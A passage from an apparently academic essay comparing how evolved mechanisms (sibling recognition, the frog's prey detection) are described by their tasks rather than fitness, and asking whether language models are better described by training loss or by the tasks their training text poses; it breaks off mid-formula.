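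Kin detection is a better answer to Fodor. Our experience of generosity and sexual disgust does not suggest that both depend on the same estimate of relatedness, or that older and younger siblings should make that estimate differently. Researchers thought of testing for this because they had considered what selection would favour. The questionnaires would have supported the hypothesis just as well if someone had thought of it without Darwin, but it is hard to see what would have prompted it.

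### Adaptive stories and the unknown past

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of telling stories about adaptation. They said biologists divided an organism into traits, invented a use for each, tried another story if the first failed, and seldom considered that a trait might be a by-product. Bones, for example, are white because they contain the calcium salts that make them hard, and the whiteness itself need not have helped our ancestors.

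Cosmides and Tooby agree that most features of organisms are not adaptations, but they attribute all complex functional organisation to selection. They reject the idea that other forces keep selection from building well-designed mechanisms, and they pointed out that no engineer had matched human vision or speech. That comparison is dated, because engineers have since built networks that recognise objects and write fluent prose. The general quality of evolved design also does not show that a particular account of a particular mechanism is true.

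Evolutionary psychologists rely on what the biologist George Williams called evidence of special design. They ask whether a trait solves an ancestral problem with such precision, economy and reliability that the fit is unlikely to be due to chance. The eye clearly meets this standard, because its lens, iris and retina suit one another and the laws of optics. But a good fit is strong evidence only if the researcher described the problem independently of the mechanism, rather than tailoring the description to match it.

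The kin-detection study does well by this standard because the pattern in the table is specific and follows from who could have seen whom as a newborn. The later dispute over timing does less well because both sides drew on evolutionary theory. Lieberman and colleagues predicted an effect of total years together, reasoning that parental care lasts until late adolescence, while Luo predicted a sensitive period. Researchers can therefore choose between the two predictions only by looking at the data.

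*Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* comes closer to what Gould and Lewontin criticized. To explain its unexpected result for same-sex siblings, it suggests that a sister risks more than a brother if incest leads to a child, so a woman would have more reason to object on her sister's behalf. This may be true, but it is a second evolutionary explanation, introduced after the data failed to fit the first, and it needs its own test.

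Some also doubt that we can know what problems our ancestors faced. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* explains that calling a trait an adaptation is a claim about history, and that researchers may know too little about ancestral conditions to tell which traits raised fitness. Evolutionary psychologists reply that they can form hypotheses about the past from studies of present-day foragers, fossils and other primates, test experimentally whether people have the predicted mechanisms, and rule out other explanations.

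This reply works better for hypotheses that assume less about the past. The newborn cue hypothesis assumes only that mothers nursed their babies where their older children could see them, and it is hard to imagine human ancestors who didn't. The claim that parental care tapered off in late adolescence depends more on how well modern foragers represent ancient ones. A hypothesis that depended on how often people cheated in Pleistocene bands would be much harder to defend.

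### From the task to the mechanism

Cosmides and Tooby (2013) compare the mind's specialised programs to the expert systems of artificial intelligence, each with its own concepts and rules that apply when the right cues appear.

Cosmides and Tooby's best-known evidence comes from the Wason selection task. A participant sees four cards, such as A, K, 4 and 7, and hears the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Turning over the A and the 7 would show whether the rule is false, but most people choose the A and the 4. People do much better when the rule is a social contract and the cards show people who might be breaking it. Cosmides and Tooby attributed the improvement to a specialised ability to detect cheats, without which exchange could not have evolved.

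Fodor objected that the two versions differ in logic, as Dickins (2003) recounts in *What can evolutionary psychology tell us about cognitive architecture?* The rule about vowels makes a claim that could be false. A rule that people under 18 must drink Coke imposes a requirement on them, so the participant only has to check whether they comply. Fodor thought this difference was enough to explain the results without appealing to evolution.

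*From Function to Structure* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1995) partly answers this. It reports that people are better at spotting cheating than other breaches of a social contract, and that general reasoning about what is permitted or required cannot account for its results. Both kinds of breach violate a requirement, so Fodor's distinction does not explain the difference in skill.

Dickins accepts for the sake of argument that the experiments are sound, but denies that they are evidence for specialised programs. Behavioural data show which responses go with which situations, but different internal arrangements can produce the same responses. An animal might return favours and punish cheats because it has a program for exchange, or because it has a general ability to learn from reward and punishment. Dickins suspects that ordinary learning may be enough to explain the exchanges among vampire bats.

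Research on inbreeding illustrates the gap he describes. In *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012) tested 663 participants to see whether people's aversion to inbreeding follows the cost to their own inclusive fitness, even when they aren't involved themselves. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* reports that choices in a large population sample closely matched this prediction, but acknowledges that the results do not reveal the mechanism, which might work through cultural norms.

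Dickins overstates his case if he means that behaviour can never help us choose between mechanisms. In the kin-detection study, the correlations counted against any mechanism that simply adds the two cues together, but they were consistent with many others. Cosmides and Tooby accept that a task does not determine a unique program. His criticism therefore weakens their picture of the mind as a collection of specialised programs more than it weakens their method of finding tasks.

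Kinship is also harder for general learning to explain than exchange is. An animal that shares food with a cheat goes hungry and can learn from that, but a child who mistakes a stepbrother for a brother gets no signal that would correct the error. Other people can tell the child who is related to whom, but Lieberman and colleagues found that years of living together predicted people's feelings better than their beliefs about relatedness did. A general learner could still come to care for whoever it grew up with, without estimating kinship. That would not explain the sexual aversion, though, unless the learner also had some reason to become less attracted to the same people.

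## Choosing among descriptions of an evolved function

If the research on kin detection is right, children who grow fond of a baby their mother is nursing have a mechanism that responds to nursed babies. We could also describe the mechanism as recognising siblings or spreading genes, and both descriptions would be true of its history. Philosophers have debated for decades how to choose among such descriptions in the simpler case of a frog that snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things.

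### The frog's mistakes

Artiga (2011), in *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, describes the leopard frog's eyesight as too poor to tell a fly from a bee, a pellet or any other small object that casts a dark shadow and moves at about the right speed. Where frogs evolved, enough of these objects were flies that snapping at them was worthwhile. Real frogs eat other prey too, but philosophers usually ignore this to keep the example simple. We can therefore say that the mechanism behind the snapping detects small dark moving things, detects flies, finds food or spreads the frog's genes.

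In a passage in the last chapter of *Vision*, Marr chose among these descriptions without giving a rule for choosing. He denied that the frog detects flies and wrote that it detects "small, moving, black spots of about the right size". But he thought that people compute properties of the surfaces in front of them, so he did not always prefer the description closest to the image.

What counts as a mistake depends on the description. Suppose the frog snaps at a healthy fly, a lead pellet someone flicks past it, and a fly full of poison. Suppose also that a sterile frog, which does nothing for its relatives, eats a healthy fly.

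| Description | Healthy fly | Lead pellet | Poisoned fly | Healthy fly, sterile frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects small dark moving things | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Detects flies | Correct | Error | Correct | Correct |
| Finds food | Correct | Error | Error | Correct |
| Spreads genes | Correct | Error | Error | Error |

The descriptions also differ on what counts as a miss. A fly that sits still does not set off the snap, which is a failure if the mechanism is for detecting flies but not if it is for detecting things that move.

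Philosophers care about these verdicts because a state that could never be wrong does not seem to represent anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes Joan, who sees a small fox and believes it is a cat. If her belief were about whatever causes it, it would be about cats or small foxes, and she would be right. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Teleological theories try to solve it by holding that what a mental state is about depends on functions, which usually come from natural selection or learning. Their defenders must then say which function the frog's state has.

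### What the users of a signal need

The philosopher Ruth Millikan treats every representation as a signal that passes from a producer to a consumer. *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up for an eagle alarm and look down for a snake alarm. The caller is the producer and the monkeys that respond are the consumers. The leopard alarm is about leopards because running up a tree helps a monkey survive when a leopard is nearby.

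In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the machinery that launches the tongue is the consumer. Millikan determines what the signal means by asking which condition explains how that machinery benefited the frog's ancestors. The machinery fed them, which required food to be where the tongue landed. On her theory, the signal therefore means that there is frog food there, as in the third row of the table.

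Millikan's theory also works for signals that vary. When a honeybee dances in the hive, the length and direction of one part of the dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar, and other bees fly accordingly. The theory assigns a location to each dance. Saying that the dance spreads genes is equally true of every dance, so it doesn't help predict where the bees will fly.

But a meal helped the ancestral frog only if many other conditions held. Oxygen and gravity were necessary, although Millikan's defenders can exclude them because they are present whether or not the frog is signalling. The condition that the fly was not infected is harder to exclude. The philosopher Karen Neander objected that, on Millikan's theory, the signal should mean something like "food that is not infected, with no crow standing nearby". Millikan replied that it could mean this only if the frog's eyes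 responded to something that carried information about infections and crows, and that no such stimulus exists.

Poison is as invisible as infection, so this reply makes it unclear whether the poisoned fly is an error. The reply also seems to exclude too much. A small dark moving spot makes it more likely that food is ahead and, where most flies are healthy, that healthy food is ahead. If this is enough for the spot to carry information about food, it should also be enough for information about healthy food.

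Paul Pietroski raises a different objection with an invented story. Creatures called kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state caused by red things. These kimu climb the nearest hill every morning to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps them away from snorf, so on Millikan's theory the brain state means that no snorf are nearby. But these kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly walk up to it.

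Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends this implication, arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. It is a better reason, but anyone relying on it to predict what the kimu would do when the flag went up would get the wrong answer.

### What the eye can respond to

Neander chose the first row of the table, as Marr did. In one of her examples, a change in the shape of haemoglobin spreads through a population of antelopes. The change increases the oxygen they take up, which lets them move to higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. They are then better nourished and leave more young. Selection favoured the change because of all these effects. Neander gives a part its most specific function, which for the haemoglobin is to take up oxygen. The later effects also depend on the antelope's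 legs, teeth and stomach.

The most specific function of the frog's visual system is to respond to small dark moving things. The system has never been able to respond to an object's nutritional value, and selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. By the same argument, the kimu's brain state is about red things.

Neander argues that selection favoured responding to light as a means of responding to objects, and not the other way round. She is answering the further claim that the frog's eye detects only light, since light is what reaches it. Her argument also supports Marr's view of human vision. We see a chair across the room as a solid object, and would not try to walk over and sit on it if we saw only a pattern of light.

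The frog makes no mistakes in the first row, so Neander's account may leave too little room for error. But a frog with damage to its thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, and on her account these attempts are errors. *How Frogs See the World* supports her by proposing that we judge theories of content by how well they fit the best scientific explanations of animals' behaviour. It concludes that Millikan's theory fails this test because the content it assigns leaves out the properties of being small, dark and moving.

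Neander is probably right about what the frog's eye does, but her description does not explain why frogs have such eyes. A frog in a pond full of moving lead pellets could snap correctly all day, by the standard of the first row, and still starve. Neander herself says the eye evolved because small dark moving things were often nutritious. Nicholas Agar tries to include both the prey's appearance and its food value in the content, which he gives as "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez argues that the content is something like "fly", because belonging to that natural kind explains why these features so often occur together.

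### A bacterium and a magnet

Fred Dretske wanted an example of a mistake that did not depend on anyone's interpretation. Some ocean bacteria that live without oxygen contain tiny magnets, which are drawn towards magnetic north and so steer the bacteria down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen, but if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they have worked correctly.

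The bacteria have only one way to detect low oxygen, so selection for detecting it was also selection for detecting the magnetic field. Adding a second fixed method, such as sensing dim light, would not settle the function, which could then be to indicate either the magnetic field or dim light. Dretske's solution in 1986 was to require learning. If an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, no fixed list of signs covers everything that might set off its internal state, but all of them are signs of that thing.

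The frog's fixed response doesn't meet this requirement, so Dretske's theory does not select any row of the table for it. A frog that had learned from its meals that a rustle or a smell also meant food would be wrong about the pellet. It would also be wrong about the poisoned fly, at least if it became ill soon enough to learn from it. But it could not learn that its own sterility had made a meal useless, so learning would not support the fourth row.

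The requirement is too strict as a general rule, because under it, senses that work without learning would have no definite content. Dretske seems to have later dropped it as a general condition, though he still thought learning was necessary for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

### Selection of and selection for

Fodor doubted that selection could choose between descriptions at all. Suppose that all the flies in a pond were small, dark and moving, and that everything small, dark and moving was a fly. A frog that snapped at flies would then eat the same meals as one that snapped at small dark moving things, and would leave as many young. Fodor concluded that we can describe the mechanism's function either way. But if the content depends on how we choose to describe the function, selection has not determined it. (A reward has the same limitation if two goals always earned it together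 while an artificial agent was in training.)

The philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* answers part of this objection. He illustrated it with a child's toy. In Artiga's version, the toy is a cylinder with three levels separated by layers with holes in them, and the holes are smaller in the lower layer. It contains small red balls, medium blue ones and large yellow ones. When a child shakes it, only the red balls reach the bottom. There has been selection *of* red balls and selection *of* small balls, but selection only *for* smallness, because only size affects where a ball ends up. A small ball of another colour would also have fallen through, while a large red one would not.

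We can apply the same test by changing what the frog eats and keeping its mechanism the same. The mechanism would still have spread if the small dark moving things had been nourishing beetles, but not if they had been flies with no food value. So there was selection for catching food, but only selection of catching flies, which counts against the second row of the table. The mechanism spread by responding to small dark moving things and thereby catching food, so the first and third rows both describe causes of its success, and the test does not help us choose between them.

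Many philosophers used a more ambitious version of the test, which Artiga calls the Target of Selection Argument. They reasoned that if flies had looked like red triangles, frogs would have evolved to detect red triangles, so the frog really detects flies. Millikan used the same reasoning to argue that it detects food. Richard Goode and Paul Griffiths pointed out that if food had not increased fitness, frogs would have evolved to catch whatever did, so by the same reasoning we would have to conclude that the frog detects "fitness-enhancing things". That description would apply to every evolved sense in every animal, so it cannot explain how any one sense differs from the others.

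Goode and Griffiths thought the mistake was to compare properties at different levels of explanation. A polar bear's coat is both warm and heavy, and Sober's test shows that selection favoured it for warmth. But they thought asking whether selection favoured it for being warm or for increasing fitness was like asking whether a ball is red or coloured. In their view, a population geneticist can say that frogs detect fitness-enhancing things, an ecologist can say that they detect flies, and a neuroanatomist can say that they detect moving dots, without disagreeing.

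Artiga replies that the comparison with colour fails because a red ball has to be coloured, whereas a warm coat doesn't have to increase fitness and probably wouldn't in a hot country. He also objects that if a representation's content depends on the observer's purposes, we have given up trying to explain how representation arises in nature.

Artiga nevertheless agrees that the Target of Selection Argument misuses Sober's test, which holds certain features of the case fixed. One difference is that Sober's imagined polar bear keeps its thick coat, whereas the argument's imagined frogs evolve a different detector. How a detector of red triangles would respond is poor evidence about what the actual frog's detector does.

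Artiga's objection to Goode and Griffiths is a serious problem for a theory of what representation is. Someone trying to identify a mechanism's task can more easily accept that several descriptions are true, but still needs a way to tell which are informative.

### One adaptive problem or many

The difficulty is greater when researchers start from a problem and look for the mechanism that solves it, as evolutionary psychologists do. Kim Sterelny and Paul Griffiths asked whether choosing a mate is one adaptive problem or many. Atkinson and Wheeler explain in *Evolutionary Psychology's Grain Problem and the Cognitive Neuroscience of Reasoning* (2003) that we could divide it into finding someone of the opposite sex, someone with good reproductive prospects and someone likely to be a good parent. We could then divide good reproductive prospects into youth, health and status. If no level of detail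 has priority, choosing one seems arbitrary. Sterelny and Griffiths called this the grain problem.

Sterelny and Griffiths argued that evolutionary psychologists have the explanation backwards. If a single device guides everything an animal does in choosing a mate, the device is our reason for treating mate choice as a single problem, so we can't use that grouping to explain the device. They also doubted that social life poses stable problems. As people get better at detecting cheats, for example, cheats find new methods, and the problem changes.

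Atkinson and Wheeler think the grain problem is worse than this, because devices also divide into parts. The biologist Richard Lewontin had asked whether evolution works on the leg, the foot, a single toe or one bone. The frog's prey-catching system can be divided in the same way, which explains some of the disagreement between Millikan and Neander. "Finds food" suits the whole system, while "detects small dark moving things" suits its visual part.

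Atkinson and Wheeler nevertheless think evolutionary psychologists can work despite the grain problem by reasoning both from problems to mechanisms and from mechanisms to problems. They use Marr's three levels to do this, but prefer to call the top one the ecological level. Their main example is reasoning about other people. Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain partly behind the eyes, impairs performance on the social-contract version of the Wason card task. But frontal lobe damage generally has little effect on standard intelligence test scores. This gives some reason to treat social reasoning as a separate problem.

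A finer division also has some support. Patients with damage on both sides of an overlapping region performed normally on tests of understanding other people's false beliefs, but had trouble recognising a faux pas in a story. Predicting what other people think may therefore involve several problems, which the brain solves in partly different ways. The evidence did not always show how finely to divide a function. When Atkinson and Wheeler wrote, researchers disagreed about whether the human amygdala, a structure involved in fear, responds specifically to social threats or to danger in general.

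Reasoning in both directions can become circular if a theorist tailors the problem to the device. Theorists could prevent this by identifying each problem without using the trait they want to explain, but Atkinson and Wheeler doubt that Darwinian explanation needs such a strict rule. Theorists could also avoid circularity with a weaker rule, under which a description may use some features of a device if it correctly predicts others.

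### What a task description has to do

These arguments suggest that a task description must meet four requirements to be more useful than "spreads genes". One, from Neander's argument about the frog's eye, is that the description must relate inputs the mechanism can receive to the outputs it gives. "Spreads genes" names no input, and the only output it names is an effect that depends on the whole body. "Avoids snorf" fails for the kimu because nothing about snorf reaches the mechanism.

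Fodor's disjunction problem and Dretske's bacteria show why a description must also specify what counts as an error. "Spreads genes" classifies some snaps as errors, including the sterile frog's. But no improvement to that frog's eyes or tongue would have given it offspring, so we learn nothing from this error about how the mechanism works. Snapping at the pellet is an informative error, because a frog with better eyesight could have ignored it.

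If we follow Millikan in emphasizing what the consumer needs, a task description must explain how the mechanism contributed to fitness. "Detects small dark moving things" explains this only if we add that such things were usually food. "Spreads genes" implies that the mechanism contributed to fitness but doesn't explain how.

Because of the grain problem, a description should also predict features of the mechanism that nobody used to formulate the description. The study of sibling recognition, for example, predicted that older and younger siblings would rely on different cues. For the frog, "finds food" predicts that it should snap less readily when it is full, and that the objects it snaps at should mostly be small enough to swallow. "Spreads genes" predicts these things only if we add that frogs leave more young when they eat well, which reintroduces the food description.

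One description of the frog that might meet all four requirements is that its prey-catching system gets food by snapping at small dark moving things, in surroundings where most such things are food. This combines what Marr called the "what" and the "why". When the frog snaps at a pellet, it fails at its task of getting food, although its eye has responded normally. Snapping at the pellet is the same kind of error as the electric fish's misjudgement of a metal sphere. In both cases, a method that usually works fails on an unusual object.

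The descriptions "gets food" and "catches small animals" may fit the frog equally well until someone finds a feature that they predict differently. Bergman thinks this indeterminacy is acceptable because it is more like ordinary vagueness than like more radical kinds of indeterminacy in meaning.

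## The argument for moving from training loss to tasks

A language model that completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" allows as many descriptions as a frog that snaps at a fly. We can say that it does what lowered its training loss, that it predicts the next token, or that it names a country's capital. The case against describing evolved minds by inclusive fitness suggests a parallel argument about networks:

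1. Training loss shaped the network as inclusive fitness shaped the mind.
2. Minds do not compute inclusive fitness. They perform tasks that their ancestors' surroundings posed.
3. Therefore, networks do not compute their training loss. They perform tasks that their training data pose.

This argument works only if the reasons for the second premise also apply to networks. Minds do not compute fitness, because its value becomes known generations too late and the choices that raise it have nothing visible in common. Neither reason obviously applies to predicting the next word in a sentence.

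Taken literally, the first half of the conclusion is true, since a network processing an unfinished sentence doesn't have the next token and so cannot compute the loss on it. But this is unimportant, because the dispute is over whether "predicts the next token" is a good enough account of what the network does compute.

### "Just a next-token predictor"

Ku and colleagues put the training objective at Marr's computational level. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024) does the same, treating next-token prediction as the goal that most language models share and leaving the algorithm and the architecture to the lower levels.

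In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) use the training objective to predict how language models will behave. They compare this to explaining an animal by the problems it had to solve. Clark's nutcracker, for example, buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than the related scrub jay, which depends less on buried food. For a language model, they divide the problem into a training task (predicting the next word), a training distribution (text from the internet) and an architecture. They conclude that we should see a model doing mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems".

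The nutcracker's problem, finding seeds, is an ecological task, so the example gives no reason to prefer a selection criterion. But McCoy and colleagues include the text as well as the loss, which makes the problem much more specific than "lower the loss".

The text also helps to answer an objection in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, by the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024). They imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so calling them next-token predictors cannot explain why only the first can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s. The description is too general, like saying that a frog's eye detects fitness-enhancing things, because it applies equally to every system of its kind. Calling the first model a predictor of text about baseball avoids this problem,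 because that description does not fit the baking model.

Grzankowski and colleagues also compare the "just next token" view with the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which selection acts only on genes. Critics of the gene's-eye view pointed out that genes have to work together in a genome, and that organisms, rather than genes, interact with the outside world. The biologist and philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, whose interactions with the world determine which replicators get copied. Grzankowski and colleagues think tokens are like genes in this respect. A model assembles its answer one token at a time, but it can do this only because it has learned how tokens fit together in sentences and paragraphs.

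The comparison is about parts and wholes, which is a separate question from whether to describe a network by its loss or by a task. A network that predicted whole paragraphs at once would not work token by token, but we would still have to decide whether to describe it by its loss or by what the paragraphs were about.

Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is closer to the parallel argument. He argues that calling a system "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of optimisation. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet a person solving a mathematics problem thinks about mathematics, not about having children. Likewise, training on prediction produced the network, but its internal workings need not look like guesses about which token usually follows which. Alexander then concedes that the analogy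 is "slightly off", because it matches evolution with the wrong process.

### Where training differs from evolution

The most important difference concerns inputs and outputs. For any passage *c*, each possible next token *x* has some probability *p*(*x*|*c*) of following it in the training distribution. The network would get its lowest average loss by outputting these probabilities. They depend only on the passage, which the network receives as input, and the network's output, *q*(*x*|*c*), estimates them.

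An organism has no input from which to work out its effect on the spread of its genes, and its outputs are movements and secretions, not estimates of that effect. An animal comparable to a network trained on prediction would only announce forecasts, and would leave more young the more accurate they were. "Makes forecasts" would correctly describe what that animal computes.

So the second premise of the parallel argument does not hold for prediction. "Predicts the next token" specifies an input, an output and what counts as an error, while "spreads genes" specifies none of these. We would need a different argument to show that networks have tasks beyond prediction.

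A second difference is that a developer can look up the formula for the loss and the training text, whereas researchers studying how people recognise siblings had to work out what cues ancestral children had. Outsiders often can't look up the text, because companies keep the training data of many leading models private, as Ku and colleagues point out.

The formula defines the best output as *p*(*x*|*c*), but nobody, not even a developer who has the training text, can write down what *p* is for ordinary English. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) raises a related problem for linguists who use language models to measure surprisal, which is the negative log of a word's probability given the words before it. It argues that a theory at Marr's computational level should let researchers understand the function well enough to discern its basic properties. Reading surprisal values off a model does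 not give them that understanding. By the same standard, "match *p*" is an incomplete theory until someone describes *p*.

Gradient descent also corrects each weight separately, whereas natural selection acts on a whole genome through one lifetime's reproduction, so a slightly harmful gene can spread alongside good ones. We should therefore expect a network to fit its loss on the training distribution more closely than an organism fits the fitness criterion in its ancestral environment.

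Grzankowski and colleagues see a closer match, based on a formal connection between reinforcement learning and selection. In their simple model, a learner picks each response with a probability proportional to its weight, and success increases the weight of the response it picked. If two responses start with a weight of 1 and a success adds 1, the first success raises the successful response's probability from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, if one type of organism makes up half a population and leaves twice as many young as the other half, it makes up 2/3 of the next generation. But pretraining raises the probability of the token that comes next in the text, whichever token the network would have picked, so the formal connection applies better to training on rewards.

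Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, make a more cautious comparison. They describe a network by its architecture, objective function and learning rule, and match these with an organism's anatomy, a fitness-related goal, and the processes of evolution and learning. Network training, like evolution and learning in organisms, can stop short of the best solution. In both cases, we can explain a feature by what the system had to do, unless the feature was an accident of history. In their main example, the objective is recognising objects in images, which modellers chose because it resembles something primates need to do. This objective is already an ecological task, so in this case there is no need to move from the loss to something else.

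### Two loops

Another difference, suggested by the admission in the Astral Codex Ten post, is that evolution built brains that learn, because the genome is too small to hold a native language or a mother's face. According to the post, brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input and adjusting themselves when the prediction is wrong. This theory is known as predictive coding. On this account, human minds come from two nested loops, with evolution as the outer loop and prediction as the inner one. For AI systems, the outer loop is companies seeking profit, and the inner loop is training on next-token prediction.

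If this is right, the counterpart of training loss is error in predicting sensations, not inclusive fitness. The next sensation arrives within moments, so neither reason for denying that minds compute fitness applies to predicting it. A brain that worked as predictive coding describes would compute predictions, among other things, so the corrected analogy no longer supports the claim that networks do something other than predict.

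The analogy does support a more modest claim, that a system may have to do something else to predict well. In the post's example, a child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". The child is then predicting by adding, and the same would be true of a network, although we can't tell from the analogy which networks add and which have memorised the answer.

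Cao and Yamins divide the loops differently, comparing the training of weights to learning during life and the choice of a network's layers and basic operations to changes in anatomy over evolution. They call this comparison an oversimplification. In their outer loop, modellers keep the architectures that do better on the same task, so there is no separate criterion such as profit.

Like evolution, gradient descent can produce systems that themselves learn. After training, large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their prompt, with no change to their weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, count this as genuine learning, though its results do not last beyond the conversation.

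The last difference is that developers have intentions. They train on next-token prediction because they want a system that writes useful text, just as a shopkeeper buys a cash register to make a profit. Grzankowski and colleagues consider whether use and intention can give a thing a new function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but once children were playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds, and it became a toy. WD-40 was made to displace water, and many people now use it as a lubricant. As far as Grzankowski and colleagues can tell, the company has not changed the basic product to lubricate better, so they say it remains a water displacer. By this standard, a model gains the function of writing medical reports if a developer trains it further on them, but not if a hospital only uses it to write them.

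### From the loss to hidden causes

A better argument for tasks starts with the loss itself. For a given passage, the network's average loss is

−Σ *p*(*x*|*c*) log *q*(*x*|*c*) = *H*(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*)

where the sum is over all possible next tokens. The first term on the right, the entropy *H*(*p*) = −Σ *p* log *p*, measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the network. The second, KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), is the extra loss from using *q* when the true probabilities are *p*. It is never negative, and is zero only when *q* = *p*. Lowering the loss therefore means bringing *q* closer to *p*.

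The probabilities in *p* have causes outside the text. What comes next in a news report depends on what happened, and what comes next in a record of a chess game depends on where the pieces are. Write *z* for a hidden cause of this kind. The rules of probability then give

*p*(*x*|*c*) = Σ *p*(*x*|*z*, *c*) *p*(*z*|*c*)

where the sum is now over the possible causes. The factor *p*(*z*|*c*) is the probability of each cause given the passage so far. A predictor with the lowest possible loss must therefore behave as if it worked out how likely each cause was, predicted the next token under each one, and averaged the results.

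For example, suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it many times and records the results as a string of H's and T's. One coin lands heads with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A network trains on many such strings. The first coin gives two heads in a row with probability 0.81 and the second with probability 0.01, so after two heads the chance that the string came from the first coin is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. The network should then predict a third head with probability 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

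| Tosses so far | Chance that it is the 0.9 coin | Right prediction for heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| H | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| HH | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| HHT | 0.90 | 0.82 |

The network receives only letters, and the formula for the loss has no term for coins. Yet the numbers in the last column are easiest to explain by saying that the predictor's task is to work out which coin produced the string. This is an ecological task in Marr's sense, because it comes from the network's surroundings and can be stated in terms of them. It also describes *p* in terms of the process that produced the text, which "match *p*" did not do.

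Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves a result about which distinctions between causes affect the loss. If an encoding gives some states of the world the same label, and the next token is predicted as well as possible from that label and the passage, the average loss is an unavoidable part plus an extra part. The extra part is zero only if all states with the same label lead to the same next-token probabilities in the passages used for training. Giving the two coins the same label would raise the loss on a toss from 0.33 to 0.69, but using one label for a gold coin and a silver coin that both landed heads with probability 0.9 would not raise the loss.

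In simulations by Berke and colleagues, perception similarly became more accurate as animals used it for more purposes. For a language model, each passage is a different use of the same knowledge about the world, so varied text requires finer distinctions. But Dalla Riva's encoding starts from the state of the world itself, while a language model has to infer that state from the passage. The theorem does not cover that inference. He also notes that the theorem describes the best possible solution and does not show that ordinary training will find it.

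There is a further difficulty with reading a task off the best predictor. Let *d* be the number of heads so far minus the number of tails. The right prediction for heads is always

(0.9 × 9^*d* + 0.1) / (9^*d* + 1)

which gives 0.89 when *d* = 2. Someone could produce strings with no coin at all, by calculating this number before each letter and writing H with that probability. The strings would come out with exactly the same frequencies, so a network trained on them would face exactly the same losses. The loss cannot determine whether the task is to infer a coin or to anticipate someone who follows a formula. We know that it is to infer a coin only because we know how the strings were made. Fodor raised the same kind of problem for the frog, but here we can resolve it by looking at the source of the data.

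### What the loss leaves open

The formula also shows that a network could make the right predictions by keeping track of only *d*, without assigning probabilities to coins. Ku and colleagues use the term "predictive sufficient statistic" for a summary of this kind, which keeps everything in a passage that is useful for prediction. They note that for some data the probabilities of the hidden causes can serve as one. A third network could store a table with an entry for every string, although strings of 20 tosses alone would need more than a million entries. All three networks would have the same learned function on strings of up to 20 tosses, but different algorithms. McCoy and colleagues analyse prediction using Bayes' rule, but say explicitly that their analysis is at Marr's computational level and that a model may reach the same behaviour without following the rule's steps.

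Evidence from real models also suggests that a shared objective allows different internal organisation. Jalouzot and colleagues compared 43 language models from ten families, all trained to predict the next token. For each layer of each model, they measured how much twelve features of a sentence, such as its grammatical structure and the frequency of its words, contributed to the differences between the model's internal states. These profiles varied mainly with a model's release date and family, and little with its broad class of architecture. Models released at different times also tend to have different training text, so the study does not show how much models would differ if they shared both the objective and the text.

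Cao and Yamins expect less variety among solutions when a task is hard. They call one task harder than another if every system that can do the first can also do the second, so the harder task has fewer solutions. Many networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer can sort photographs into a thousand kinds of object. By this reasoning, a network that has to predict all kinds of text has fewer options than one that predicts coin tosses, and it cannot use a complete table. But a smaller set can still contain very different solutions, as the two remaining networks for the coins show.

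Real training also doesn't reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose a predictor picks the more likely coin, and so predicts heads with probability 0.9 after either one head or two. Its average loss is 0.03 above the minimum after one head, but only 0.0005 above it after two. Training does very little to remove an error that small, so a network may never distinguish 0.89 from 0.9. Dalla Riva makes the general point that when there is pressure to keep a network simple, distinctions that reduce the loss only slightly tend to disappear first.

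Imperfect minimisation can matter a great deal on tasks with a single right answer. Take decoding a message written in a simple cipher. By Bayes' rule, the best output is the one with the highest value of

*P*(input|output) × *P*(output)

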